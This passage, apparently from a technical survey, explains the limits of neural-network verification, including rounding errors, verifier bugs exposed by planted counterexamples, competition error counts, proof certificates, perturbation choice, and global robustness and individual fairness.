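| graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the most vulnerable. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones. Its looser bounds gave it an accidental safety margin, although Jia and Rinard could still make it give wrong answers with specially constructed networks.

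Dimming the images made these failures easier to find, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network over the real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. To test practical soundness, the researchers made five versions of an MNIST classifier that behave normally on some systems and give wrong answers on others, depending on the number format or the order of operations. In PyTorch on a graphics card, one version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when they were processed in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when they were processed one at a time.

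The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten missed the behaviour that depended on the number format. Three of the networks had behaviour that depended on the order of operations. All ten configurations caught the easiest of these, six missed the next, and all ten missed the hardest. The hardest never misbehaved on the eight systems tested, but the researchers argue that a verifier should still catch it, because listing every order that a system might use is very hard.

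These networks were deliberately designed to mislead, so the results are weak evidence of how often proofs fail for ordinary networks. The results matter most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. For an ordinary network, the main danger is a proof with a margin close to zero.

Using higher-precision arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem, because the verifier would still analyse a different computation from the one the classifier runs.

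### Hidden counterexamples

Bugs in verifiers can be hard to notice, because if nobody can find a counterexample to a reported proof, the proof may be correct or the counterexample may just be hard to find. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property of a set of vision transformers. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

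Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by planting counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify chosen points and to resist attacks elsewhere in the ball. They then discarded every planted point for which strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, found a counterexample in the ball. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps to explain why attacks missed them.

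Three verifiers reported proofs of properties that planted counterexamples show to be false. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties when they split on ReLUs. Both relied on the library auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved by a different distance. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for a network with a different non-linear function and for two vision transformers, and the exact cause remains unknown.

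The shared bug also shows that agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because two programs built on the same library can make the same mistake.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The competition now includes two benchmarks designed to expose such errors. One is a version of SoundnessBench. In 2025 all its properties were false, so any "unsat" answer probably meant a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The 2026 version also contains true properties, so a verifier that always answers "sat" would get some of them wrong.

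The other benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks, much as the NP-completeness proofs do. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated them so that the right answers are known in advance.

Ladner and colleagues give the number of incorrect results for each verifier in the main track:

| Verifier | Correct answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
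|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 in distribution shift, 3 in aircraft networks |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

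The other five verifiers had none. These totals include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. The counterexample errors are much less dangerous because a user can detect them. Agate's developer, David Shriver, partly blames its poor result on a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The safeNLP results fit this explanation, since other verifiers found 662 false properties there, and Agate had 661 incorrect results and no valid counterexamples.

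The count can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually detect one only when another verifier finds a counterexample. SobolBox's "unsat" answers are estimates, yet it has only two recorded errors. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's extra proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

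### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also complicates the check on a "sat" answer. A verifier and the organisers' computer may calculate slightly different outputs for the same input, so earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. But the tolerance can also admit false counterexamples. In the example network at radius 0.49996, B can score at most 0.99992, so the property is true, yet (0.49996, 0) would pass as a counterexample with a tolerance of 0.0001. One verifier could prove the property and another could refute it, and both would count as correct.

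Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and ignore any output values the verifier reported.

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and it shows that any verifier that answered "unsat" was wrong.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the result cannot count against other verifiers.

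This prevents a tolerance from making a true property count as false, but the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic. If it adds the numbers as in the 32-bit calculation above, (0.5 − 2^−25, 0.25) will count as an exact counterexample, and a verifier whose proof is correct over the real numbers will be penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in such borderline cases depends on the program that runs the network.

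### Bounds that allow for rounding

A verifier can account for rounding errors by using interval arithmetic, which rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. For the example network at radii below 0.5, rounding can raise each of h1 and h2 by at most 2^−25, and rounding the final sum can add at most another 2^−24. A proof that the margin is greater than 2^−23 in real arithmetic therefore also proves robustness for the 32-bit program.

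PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but do not claim this for graphics cards. The analysis also has to match the program that will run. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds cover the running network if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations, but may not if the order differs. The verifiers DeepPoly and DeepZ allow for rounding, but both missed the hardest network. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can state the number format, as Roy and colleagues explain, but this does not fix the order of operations.

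Jia and Rinard warn against trying to compensate for rounding error by verifying a slightly larger ball, for example proving robustness at radius 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999. Without a bound on the error, nobody knows how much larger the ball must be.

One proposed alternative is to restrict the numbers the network uses. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed steps, the exact result of each layer is also a multiple of a known step. As long as that step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding the computed result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any system. However, researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

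### Verifying the code

Another approach is to verify the program itself. A C program specifies the number format and the operations, and general software verifiers already check C programs for bugs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The right answers are known, in some cases because the researchers tried every possible 32-bit input.

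One program checks that the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, never decreases as x increases. This is true for real numbers, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The second result is too small because its denominator rounds up.

On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and incorrect answers for 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped. Most improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of the benchmark appeared, but they are still far from handling the image classifiers in the competition.

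### Proof certificates

Instead of trusting a large verifier, users can ask it for a certificate that a much smaller program can check. For an "unsat" answer, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a certificate with three parts:

- a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases
- for each final case, a list of multipliers that combine its linear constraints into a contradiction
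- a justification for each bound that the verifier derived from a ReLU

The multipliers come from the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, one can always multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them to get an impossible statement, such as 0.8 ≥ 1. Checking the multipliers takes only arithmetic, even if finding them is hard.

For the example network at radius 0.4, the certificate has to show that B cannot score 1 or more. It can use the same three cases as branch and bound:

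| Case | Constraints to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off | h1 + h2 ≥ 1, h1 = 0, h2 ≤ 0.8 | 0.8 ≥ 1 |
| h1 on, h2 off | h1 + h2 ≥ 1, h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = 0, x1 ≤ 0.4, x2 ≤ 0.4 | 0.8 ≥ 1 |
| h1 on, h2 on | h1 + h2 ≥ 1, h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 0.4 (used twice) | 0.8 ≥ 1 |

The bound h2 ≤ 0.8 in the first case follows from adding x1 ≤ 0.4 and −x2 ≤ 0.4, which shows that the second ReLU's input is at most 0.8, so its output is too. The checker repeats these sums and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and it does not depend on how the verifier found the proof.

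Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, producing certificates added an average overhead of 5.7%, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original problem. But a certificate can become very large because it has to record every split.

The checker could also have a bug, so researchers have begun to verify checkers too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The researchers used Imandra to prove the part of the Farkas lemma they needed, and wrote a procedure to convert existing certificates into the checker's format.

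A certificate applies only to the constraints given to the checker. If those constraints describe the network over the real numbers, the certificate does not cover rounding when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. If the verifier parses a layer incorrectly and passes the same error to the checker, the certificate may be valid for the wrong network.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that each proof-producing method is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot test most others. Marabou's method relies on simplex, whereas the most successful verifiers use bound propagation. NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own work on certificates, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require a proof with every "unsat" answer.

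## What a proof about a norm ball leaves out

Even a correct proof establishes only that the network's predicted class stays the same throughout one ball. People usually want to know whether the network gives the right answer on every input that means the same thing, including those it will receive in use.

### When the right answer changes inside the ball

If a change within the norm ball turns an untidy 7 into a genuine 9, a network that classifies both correctly still violates local robustness, and a verifier can report the 9 as a counterexample.

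In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often verifiers report correct behaviour as a violation. They ran α,β-CROWN on networks from past competitions, with 1,000 random images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's answer for that image, and an expert may accept more than one answer. They used other classifiers in place of the expert, accepting a label if at least three of nine classifiers chose it for MNIST, or at least four of 13 for CIFAR-10. They then checked the results by eye for one network per dataset, at a radius of 0.03.

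| Dataset | Counterexamples | False positives according to the classifiers | False positives after the check by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports 12.86% for MNIST, but its counts give 11.4%. The classifiers missed more than half of the false positives in both datasets, so they were a poor substitute for a person.

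At a radius of 0.03, a pixel can change by only 3% of its range, which is too little to turn a clear 0 into a 6. In one of the paper's examples, the original image already looks like both digits. The problem there is probably that an ambiguous image was given a single label, and a smaller ball would not fix that.

Afzal and colleagues therefore tried a weaker property that allows any label the other classifiers accept for the original image. On the same MNIST network, false positives fell from 79 to 22. But the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307, while genuine counterexamples rose from 616 to 660. Most of the balls that had produced a false positive evidently also contained a real error. They conclude that ordinary local robustness can be too conservative, and their counts support this for about 1% of the images.

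The opposite failure, excessive invariance, occurs when the network keeps its class although the right answer changes. It is harder to notice because the verifier reports success. The example network outputs A throughout the ball of radius 0.4 around (−0.5, 0). Suppose the right answer is B wherever x1 is below −0.8. The proof is still valid, but it now guarantees that the network is wrong everywhere in the ball where x1 is between −0.9 and −0.8. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens with real networks. They made small changes to images that altered the class people assigned, although the networks were provably robust to changes of that size.

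How much this matters depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.5, every ball around an MNIST image contains the same uniform grey image, so no classifier can be robust around images of two different digits. At a radius of 0.4, the balls still contain images in which the original strokes have faded from 1 to 0.6 and new strokes have been added at 0.4, which leaves a lot of room to draw a different digit.

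Most experiments use much smaller radii. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images of different classes in standard datasets lie far apart compared with the usual radii. This fits MNIST, where the two closest test images are 0.33 apart, so balls of radius 0.1 around them cannot overlap. The datasets themselves therefore don't force a classifier to trade accuracy for robustness at such radii. This conclusion is limited, because the distance between two real photographs does not determine what the images between them look like. Still, at radii of 2/255 or 8/255, crossing into another class seems a much smaller risk than starting from an ambiguous image.

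### Changes that no small ball contains

Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right does not change which digit it is. But pixels along the edge of a stroke can go from black to white, so the L∞ distance between the two images can be close to 1. A ball of radius 0.1 around the original excludes the shifted image, and a ball large enough to include it contains nearly every possible image. Rotation and blur cause the same problem.

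The usual remedy is to put the transformation in front of the network and treat its strength as the input. Take the example network at (0, 0.8), where B scores 0.8 and A wins. Let "blur" move both inputs towards their average, 0.4, with a strength z from 0 (no blur) to 1 (full blur). A new first layer computes:

- x1 = 0.4z
- x2 = 0.8 − 0.4z

The combined network has one input, z, and the property is that A has the higher score for every z between 0 and 1. Since x1 + x2 is always 0.8 and x1 − x2 is never positive, B's score is always 0.8 and the property is true. Full blur moves the input by an L∞ distance of 0.4, but the network is locally robust around (0, 0.8) only up to a radius of 0.1.

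Duong and three colleagues automated this in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026). Their program, VeriS, handles two kinds of change. One kind applies the same filter everywhere, as motion blur does to an image or an echo does to a sound. The filtered version of a given input is fixed, so the new layer can be a single linear layer that mixes the original and filtered versions in proportion to z.

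The other kind varies from place to place. In time-warping, for instance, parts of a recording speed up or slow down. Each new value is a weighted average of the old values near the shifted position, where a value at distance k has weight max(0, 1 − |k|). Verifiers handle absolute values badly, so VeriS rewrites |k| as ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k). It also merges neighbouring linear operations. Without these two steps, the verifier solved none of the 1,944 time-warping problems.

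VeriS can pass the combined network to an existing verifier. The table gives NeuralSAT's results for filters as properties proved, properties refuted and timeouts.

| Input | Up to 10% strength | Up to 50% | Up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoken commands | 360 / 0 / 0 | 349 / 1 / 10 | 296 / 45 / 19 |
| images (motion blur) | 523 / 17 / 0 | 374 / 145 / 21 | 202 / 294 / 44 |
| heart recordings | 248 / 5 / 35 | 153 / 79 / 56 | 77 / 174 / 37 |

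For time-warping, the verifier proved 947 properties, refuted none and ran out of time on the other 997. Because about half of the properties are undecided, it is hard to know whether the lack of counterexamples means that warping leaves the signals' structure intact, as the paper suggests.

The researchers also tried a simpler approach, which computes the range of each pixel or sample under the filter and verifies the box that results. It proved none of the 3,564 problems, while VeriS proved 2,582. The box ignores how the values change together. In the blur example, x1 ranges from 0 to 0.4 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.8, so the box includes (0.4, 0.8), a point that no amount of blur produces. At that point B scores 1.2 and the classifier picks B.

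VeriS covers only the line between the original image and one filtered version. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), Duong, Nguyen and colleagues give each weight of the filter its own variable and add independent noise to each pixel. On five image classifiers, they found counterexamples in 24% to 99% of cases, compared with 0% to 20% for pixel noise alone. They counted a counterexample only if it scored close to the original on a measure of perceptual similarity.

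These figures need some care because the set of inputs contains more than blurred images, and the extra images can only add counterexamples. In the paper's example of a blur at any angle from 0° to 45°, 11 weights can each be as high as 1/5, so they can add up to 2.2. The weights of an ordinary blur add up to 1, so some images in the set are much brighter than any blur would make them.

Camera movements are harder still, because the new pixel values depend non-linearly on the angle. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports proofs for competition networks when the camera turns by up to 5° or moves by up to a metre. When the camera rolled, which rotates the picture, 61% of the MNIST cases and 69% of the CIFAR-10 cases were proved robust. When it pitched up or down, the shares were 5% and 10%. No cases were proved robust for the traffic-sign networks under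 any of the six movements, though a missing proof is not a counterexample. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark covers far smaller movements. Ladner and colleagues give typical values of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees.

When a change to an image has no convenient formula, a second neural network can stand in for the formula. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, a generator takes an MNIST image and a few numbers describing a slant, and produces the slanted image, which a second network then classifies. The verifier treats the generator and classifier as one network and lets the numbers describing the slant vary within a ball. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce from that ball. It does not cover realistic slants that the generator never produces, and a counterexample may be of no interest if the generated image is not a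 slanted digit.

### Boxes around sentences

Text has no pixels to perturb, and changing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark instead starts from rewordings. It covers two tasks where mistakes matter: recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and recognising medical questions to which a chatbot could give harmful advice. Its designers proceeded as follows:

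1. Take a sentence of the class to be recognised.
2. Produce variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words, and by asking the language model Vicuna to rephrase the sentence.
3. Turn each variant into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a network that tries to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The benchmark uses vectors of 30 numbers.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
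5. Ask the verifier to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the expected class.

The verifier takes vectors as input, not sentences. Suppose that three rewordings have the vectors (−0.4, 0.2), (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.1), and that the example network is the classifier. In the smallest box around them, B scores at most 0.7, so the classifier outputs A everywhere in the box and the proof succeeds. If a fourth rewording has the vector (0.6, 0.5), which is outside the box, B scores 1.2 and the classifier outputs B. The proof is still correct but does not cover the fourth sentence, and nobody can tell this without running Sentence-BERT on that sentence.

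The box can also include too much. Most of its points are not the vector of any sentence, and some may belong to sentences with a different meaning. Each counterexample to the 662 false properties in the 2026 competition is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to anything a person could type.

*NLP Verification* (2024), which describes the method behind the benchmark, calls this the embedding gap. It proposes to measure the gap by automatically generating more rewordings and testing how well the verified regions generalise to them, which gives an estimate of how many new rewordings a proof is likely to cover. A guarantee about sentences would also need a proof about Sentence-BERT, which is much larger than the classifier and which the benchmark leaves out.

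### From one input to many

Even when the region is well chosen, each proof concerns one input, and certified accuracy summarises many such proofs at a single radius. In the example network, the largest safe radius is 0.5 at (0, 0), 0.75 at (−0.5, 0) and 0.1 at (0, 0.8). At radius 0.3, the first two inputs both count as robust, although the second has a much larger margin.

A robustness distribution keeps the radius for each input, called the critical ε value. Bosman et al. estimate these values with a complete verifier and a variant of binary search that tests several radii at the same time. A proof at one radius lets the search skip all smaller radii, and a counterexample lets it skip all larger ones. Testing several at once helps because nobody knows in advance which queries will finish quickly and which will run out of time or memory.

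For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the critical ε values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. In such a distribution, most inputs have fairly small critical ε values and a few have much larger ones. But most networks trained on adversarial examples did not follow this pattern, so it would be unsafe to assume it for a new network and extrapolate from a handful of values.

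The researchers found no significant difference between training and test images on these 12 networks, which suggests that the distribution will look similar for new images from the same source. This is still a statistical estimate, and it provides little evidence about images from a different scanner or country.

An image with a large critical ε on one network usually had a large one on others too, though the correlation was weaker for test images. Some images that were easy to perturb on one network needed a considerably larger change on another. The radius therefore depends on both the image and the network, so a result for one network cannot be assumed to hold for another. Properties that cover all inputs would remove the need to sample, but they are much harder to prove.

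### Choosing the radius

Even with a distribution of radii, someone must decide how large a radius is large enough. Researchers mostly reuse values such as 8/255 because earlier papers used them. This makes results comparable, but the values are not based on any particular camera or sensor.

A 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, defines a network's domain as its set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment (quoted in Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*). On that view, the perturbations to verify should follow from the conditions the system will meet in operation.

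Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, tried to work this way with a program that looks for early signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it. The program distinguishes four kinds of anomaly, each with three levels of urgency. Ordinary code first condenses measurements of spin and friction into histograms. Two networks with ten ReLUs each then classify two of the four anomalies.

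Together with experts on the satellite, the team chose six perturbations: three kinds of random noise, a slow drift in the sensor, a change in the scale of the signal, and missing data. They expressed the strength of all but the last as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(power of the signal / power of the change)

A ratio of 20 decibels means that the signal has 100 times the power of the change, which for a change of scale corresponds to 10%. At 35 decibels, the typical size of the change is about 1.8% of the signal's. The team tested changes of scale down to 20 decibels and the other changes down to 35, because the classifier was never robust below these limits. The limits therefore depend partly on the classifier and not only on what happens in orbit. The method finds where robustness ends, but experts still have to judge whether the classifier tolerates large enough changes.

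Marabou could not analyse the code that produces the histograms, so for each recording the team applied the perturbation ten times, computed the ten histograms and drew a box around them. Using 100 perturbed copies instead of ten made the box only about 2% wider and took roughly nine times as long. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the box may leave out histograms the perturbation can produce and include others it cannot. Marabou's proofs are complete for the box, but the link between the perturbation and the box depends on sampling, much as it does in safeNLP.

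The results also depended on which mistakes count. Changing the scale by more than 2% strongly affected the classification, mostly by changing the level of urgency. The network was quite robust to changes of scale when the team checked only whether it still detected an anomaly. Strong Poisson noise was more worrying, since the share of recordings on which the network could miss the anomaly reached 100%.

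Longuet and colleagues also proved properties that are not tied to a single recording. They looked for simple conditions on a histogram that guarantee its class, such as an upper limit on each bar combined with a range for a weighted sum of the bars. They found such conditions for three of the four classes in one network, but none for the other network. The conditions for the lowest level of urgency exclude 11% of that class's histograms.

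## From robustness to individual fairness

A proof of local robustness covers one ball and leaves the rest of the input space open. Global robustness removes the fixed input and compares all pairs of nearby inputs:

for every x and x', if ‖x − x'‖∞ ≤ ε, then x and x' get the same class

Individual fairness requires similar individuals to receive the same or similar decisions, so it is also a statement about pairs. Only a classifier that gives every input the same class can satisfy the global robustness formula above, and individual fairness has the same difficulty, though it is harder to see there.

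### A chain of small steps

A classifier that satisfies the formula must give every input the same class. Any two inputs can be connected by a sequence of inputs along a straight line, each at most ε from the one before. Each input in the sequence has the same class as the one before it, so the first and last have the same class.

In the example network, with ε = 0.2, the walk from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.6) takes three steps.

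| Input | Score of B | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | A |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | A |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | A |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | B |

The last step changes the class, so the network is not globally robust at radius 0.2. It isn't globally robust at a smaller radius either, because the walk then takes more steps and one of them still has to cross from A to B.

The walk doesn't have to be straight, because a chain of small steps joins any two inputs on a connected domain (one that isn't split into separate pieces). The argument fails only if the domain has gaps wider than ε. For example, a classifier could satisfy the formula at radius 0.1 if its only inputs were the MNIST test images, which are all more than 0.1 apart, but the network accepts every greyscale image, including those that fill the gaps between the test images.

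*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) points out one exception that depends on ties. If two classes have equal scores throughout a strip of width ε, and either class counts as correct there, no two inputs within ε of each other are forced into different classes. Trained networks rarely have such a strip by accident, so researchers have changed the property or the classifier to create something like it.

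### Requiring robustness only where the network is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, consider only pairs in which the network is confident about at least one input:

for every x and x', if ‖x − x'‖∞ ≤ ε and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x' get the same class

This breaks the chain, which has to pass through inputs near the boundary, where confidence is low. In the example network, the score of B changes by at most 0.4 between inputs that are 0.2 apart. A confidence above 60% means a lead of more than 0.405, so moving by 0.2 cannot change the class, and the property holds at radius 0.2 with κ = 60%. The inputs (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) no longer violate it, because the network's confidence is only 55% at each.

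The researchers tested networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people. For a credit-risk network, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. For the other three, they report proofs at every threshold above 0.5. These proofs may be less reassuring than they look, because with two classes the winning class always has at least 0.5 confidence. A threshold of 0.5 therefore excludes only ties, and the chain argument applies again. A proof just above 0.5 at a sizeable radius suggests that the network hardly changes its answer as its continuous inputs vary.

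A high threshold can also make the property hold trivially. Dividing both scores in the example network by 100 leaves every predicted class unchanged. But if x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the confidence then never exceeds 50.3%, so the network satisfies the property with κ = 60% at every radius. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs have confidence above it.

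In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 property can also be too strict. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a dog with 95% confidence, but changing a few pixels makes it classify the photograph as a cat with 60% confidence. This violates the 2024 property at κ = 80%, but it does no harm if the system sends every prediction with confidence below 80% to a person. Their symmetric version requires the same class only when the confidence is above κ at both inputs. In the example network at radius 0.2, the symmetric version already holds with κ = 55%. The 2024 property fails at that threshold because (0.61, 0) gets class B with 55.5% confidence while (0.41, 0) gets class A.

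### Letting the classifier abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) changes the classifier as well as the property. It adds an "abstain" answer and requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A network modified to abstain whenever its confidence is κ or lower meets this requirement exactly when the original network satisfies the symmetric property with threshold κ.

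Leino and colleagues decide when to abstain from Lipschitz constants instead. Let K_i be the constant for the score of class i, let j be the class with the highest score, and let r be a radius. The score of "abstain" is the largest value, over all rival classes i, of:

f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)r

If the leader still scores more than this, no input within r of x can change the class.

Setting r = ε/2 makes the classifier globally robust at radius ε. If two inputs within ε of each other received different classes, the point halfway between them would again have to be assigned both. In the example network, K is 0 for A and 2 for B, so at ε = 0.2 the classifier abstains when the score of B is between 0.8 and 1.2.

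A classifier that always abstains is also globally robust, so the property is useful only if the classifier is also accurate. During training, Leino and colleagues treat "abstain" as a class that is never the right answer. On MNIST, their network classified 63% of the test images correctly with provable robustness at an L2 radius of 1.58. Someone else still has to decide on a loan applicant when the classifier abstains.

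One can also compare outputs instead of classes. In the general form given in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025), inputs within ε of each other must have outputs within δ of each other. Along a chain of n steps of at most ε each, the outputs can differ by up to nδ, so they no longer have to be equal. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses (ε, δ)-global robustness as its main example.

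### Violations that take two runs

The example network assigns class A to (0.4, 0.4) and class B to (0.6, 0.6). Neither output is an error by itself, but together they violate global robustness. Global robustness is therefore a 2-safety property, meaning that it takes two runs of the same network to show a violation. Local robustness is an ordinary safety property because the expected class is known in advance, so a single run that returns a different class is a counterexample.

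2-safety properties belong to a larger family of requirements on several runs of a program, which Clarkson and Schneider introduced in *Hyperproperties* (2009). One of their examples is secure information flow. To check that a program doesn't leak a password, one can compare two runs that differ only in the password and see whether an outsider could tell them apart. Individual fairness has the same structure, with a protected attribute (an input such as sex or race that should not change the decision) in place of the password.

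Verifiers for ordinary properties can check a 2-safety property through self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one. The example network then becomes one with four inputs and four ReLUs, so there are up to 16 on/off patterns instead of four. The search region also grows from a small ball to the whole input space.

Bounding the two copies separately works badly. If x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, a zonotope bounds the score of B between 0 and 3, so the bounds allow the two copies to differ by 3. But the scores of two inputs 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2. Athavale and colleagues' 2026 verifier, TwoSafe, therefore also tracks the difference between the copies, layer by layer. It starts by writing each pair of input values in terms of one shared variable s and two separate ones, u and v, all between −1 and 1. For ε = 0.1 and values from 0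 to 1:

x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05u
x' = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05v

These formulas produce exactly the pairs of values between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1. The verifier would miss real pairs if the copies shared all their variables, and would not account for how close the inputs are if the copies shared none.

Athavale and colleagues report that the previous method handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handles one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. These networks are still far smaller than the image classifiers that local verifiers handle.

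### Fairness as a Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. They let the classifier decide partly at random, so that M(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome for person x. The condition is:

for every x and y, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

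Here d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different two people are for the task, and D is the statistical distance between the two lists. With two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, D is the difference between the two people's chances of getting the loan. If one applicant has a 70% chance and another is at distance 0.1, the second applicant's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

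More than one classifier can satisfy the condition, and one that gives everyone the same chance always does. Dwork and colleagues let the lender choose the classifier that minimises its own losses while satisfying the condition. A linear program can find this classifier.

A classifier can avoid the chain argument by randomizing its decisions. A deterministic classifier gives each outcome a probability of 0 or 1, so D is always 0 or 1, and any two people at a distance below 1 must get the same decision. On a connected range of people, this again means the same decision for everyone. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition by adding a constant to the right-hand side. But Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that for a single deterministic classifier on a convex domain, the constant would have to be at least 1,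 which permits any decisions at all.

Randomness also means that the same applicant could get different answers on different days. Wu, Chen and Liu study a remedy that draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose approval probability is at least r. Repeated applications then get the same answer. Two applicants with approval probabilities of 60% and 70% get different decisions only if r falls between those values, which has a probability of 10%. But once r is fixed, some nearly identical applicants get different decisions.

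### The forms that verifiers check

Verifiers usually analyse deterministic networks, so they need a yes-or-no version of the condition. One follows directly from Dwork and colleagues' definition. Set d(x, y) to 0 if two people count as similar and to 1 if they do not. The condition then requires equal decisions for similar people and nothing for anyone else. (This d need not satisfy the triangle inequality, but Dwork and colleagues don't require that.)

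It remains to define "similar". John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, give attributes their own tolerances:

for every x and x', if |x_i − x'_i| ≤ ε_i for every attribute i, then x and x' get the same class

Different tolerances give different properties.

| Tolerance for protected attributes | Tolerance for other attributes | Property |
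|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | global robustness in the L∞ norm |
| unlimited | 0 | equal decisions when only protected attributes differ |
| unlimited | small | the same, with slack |

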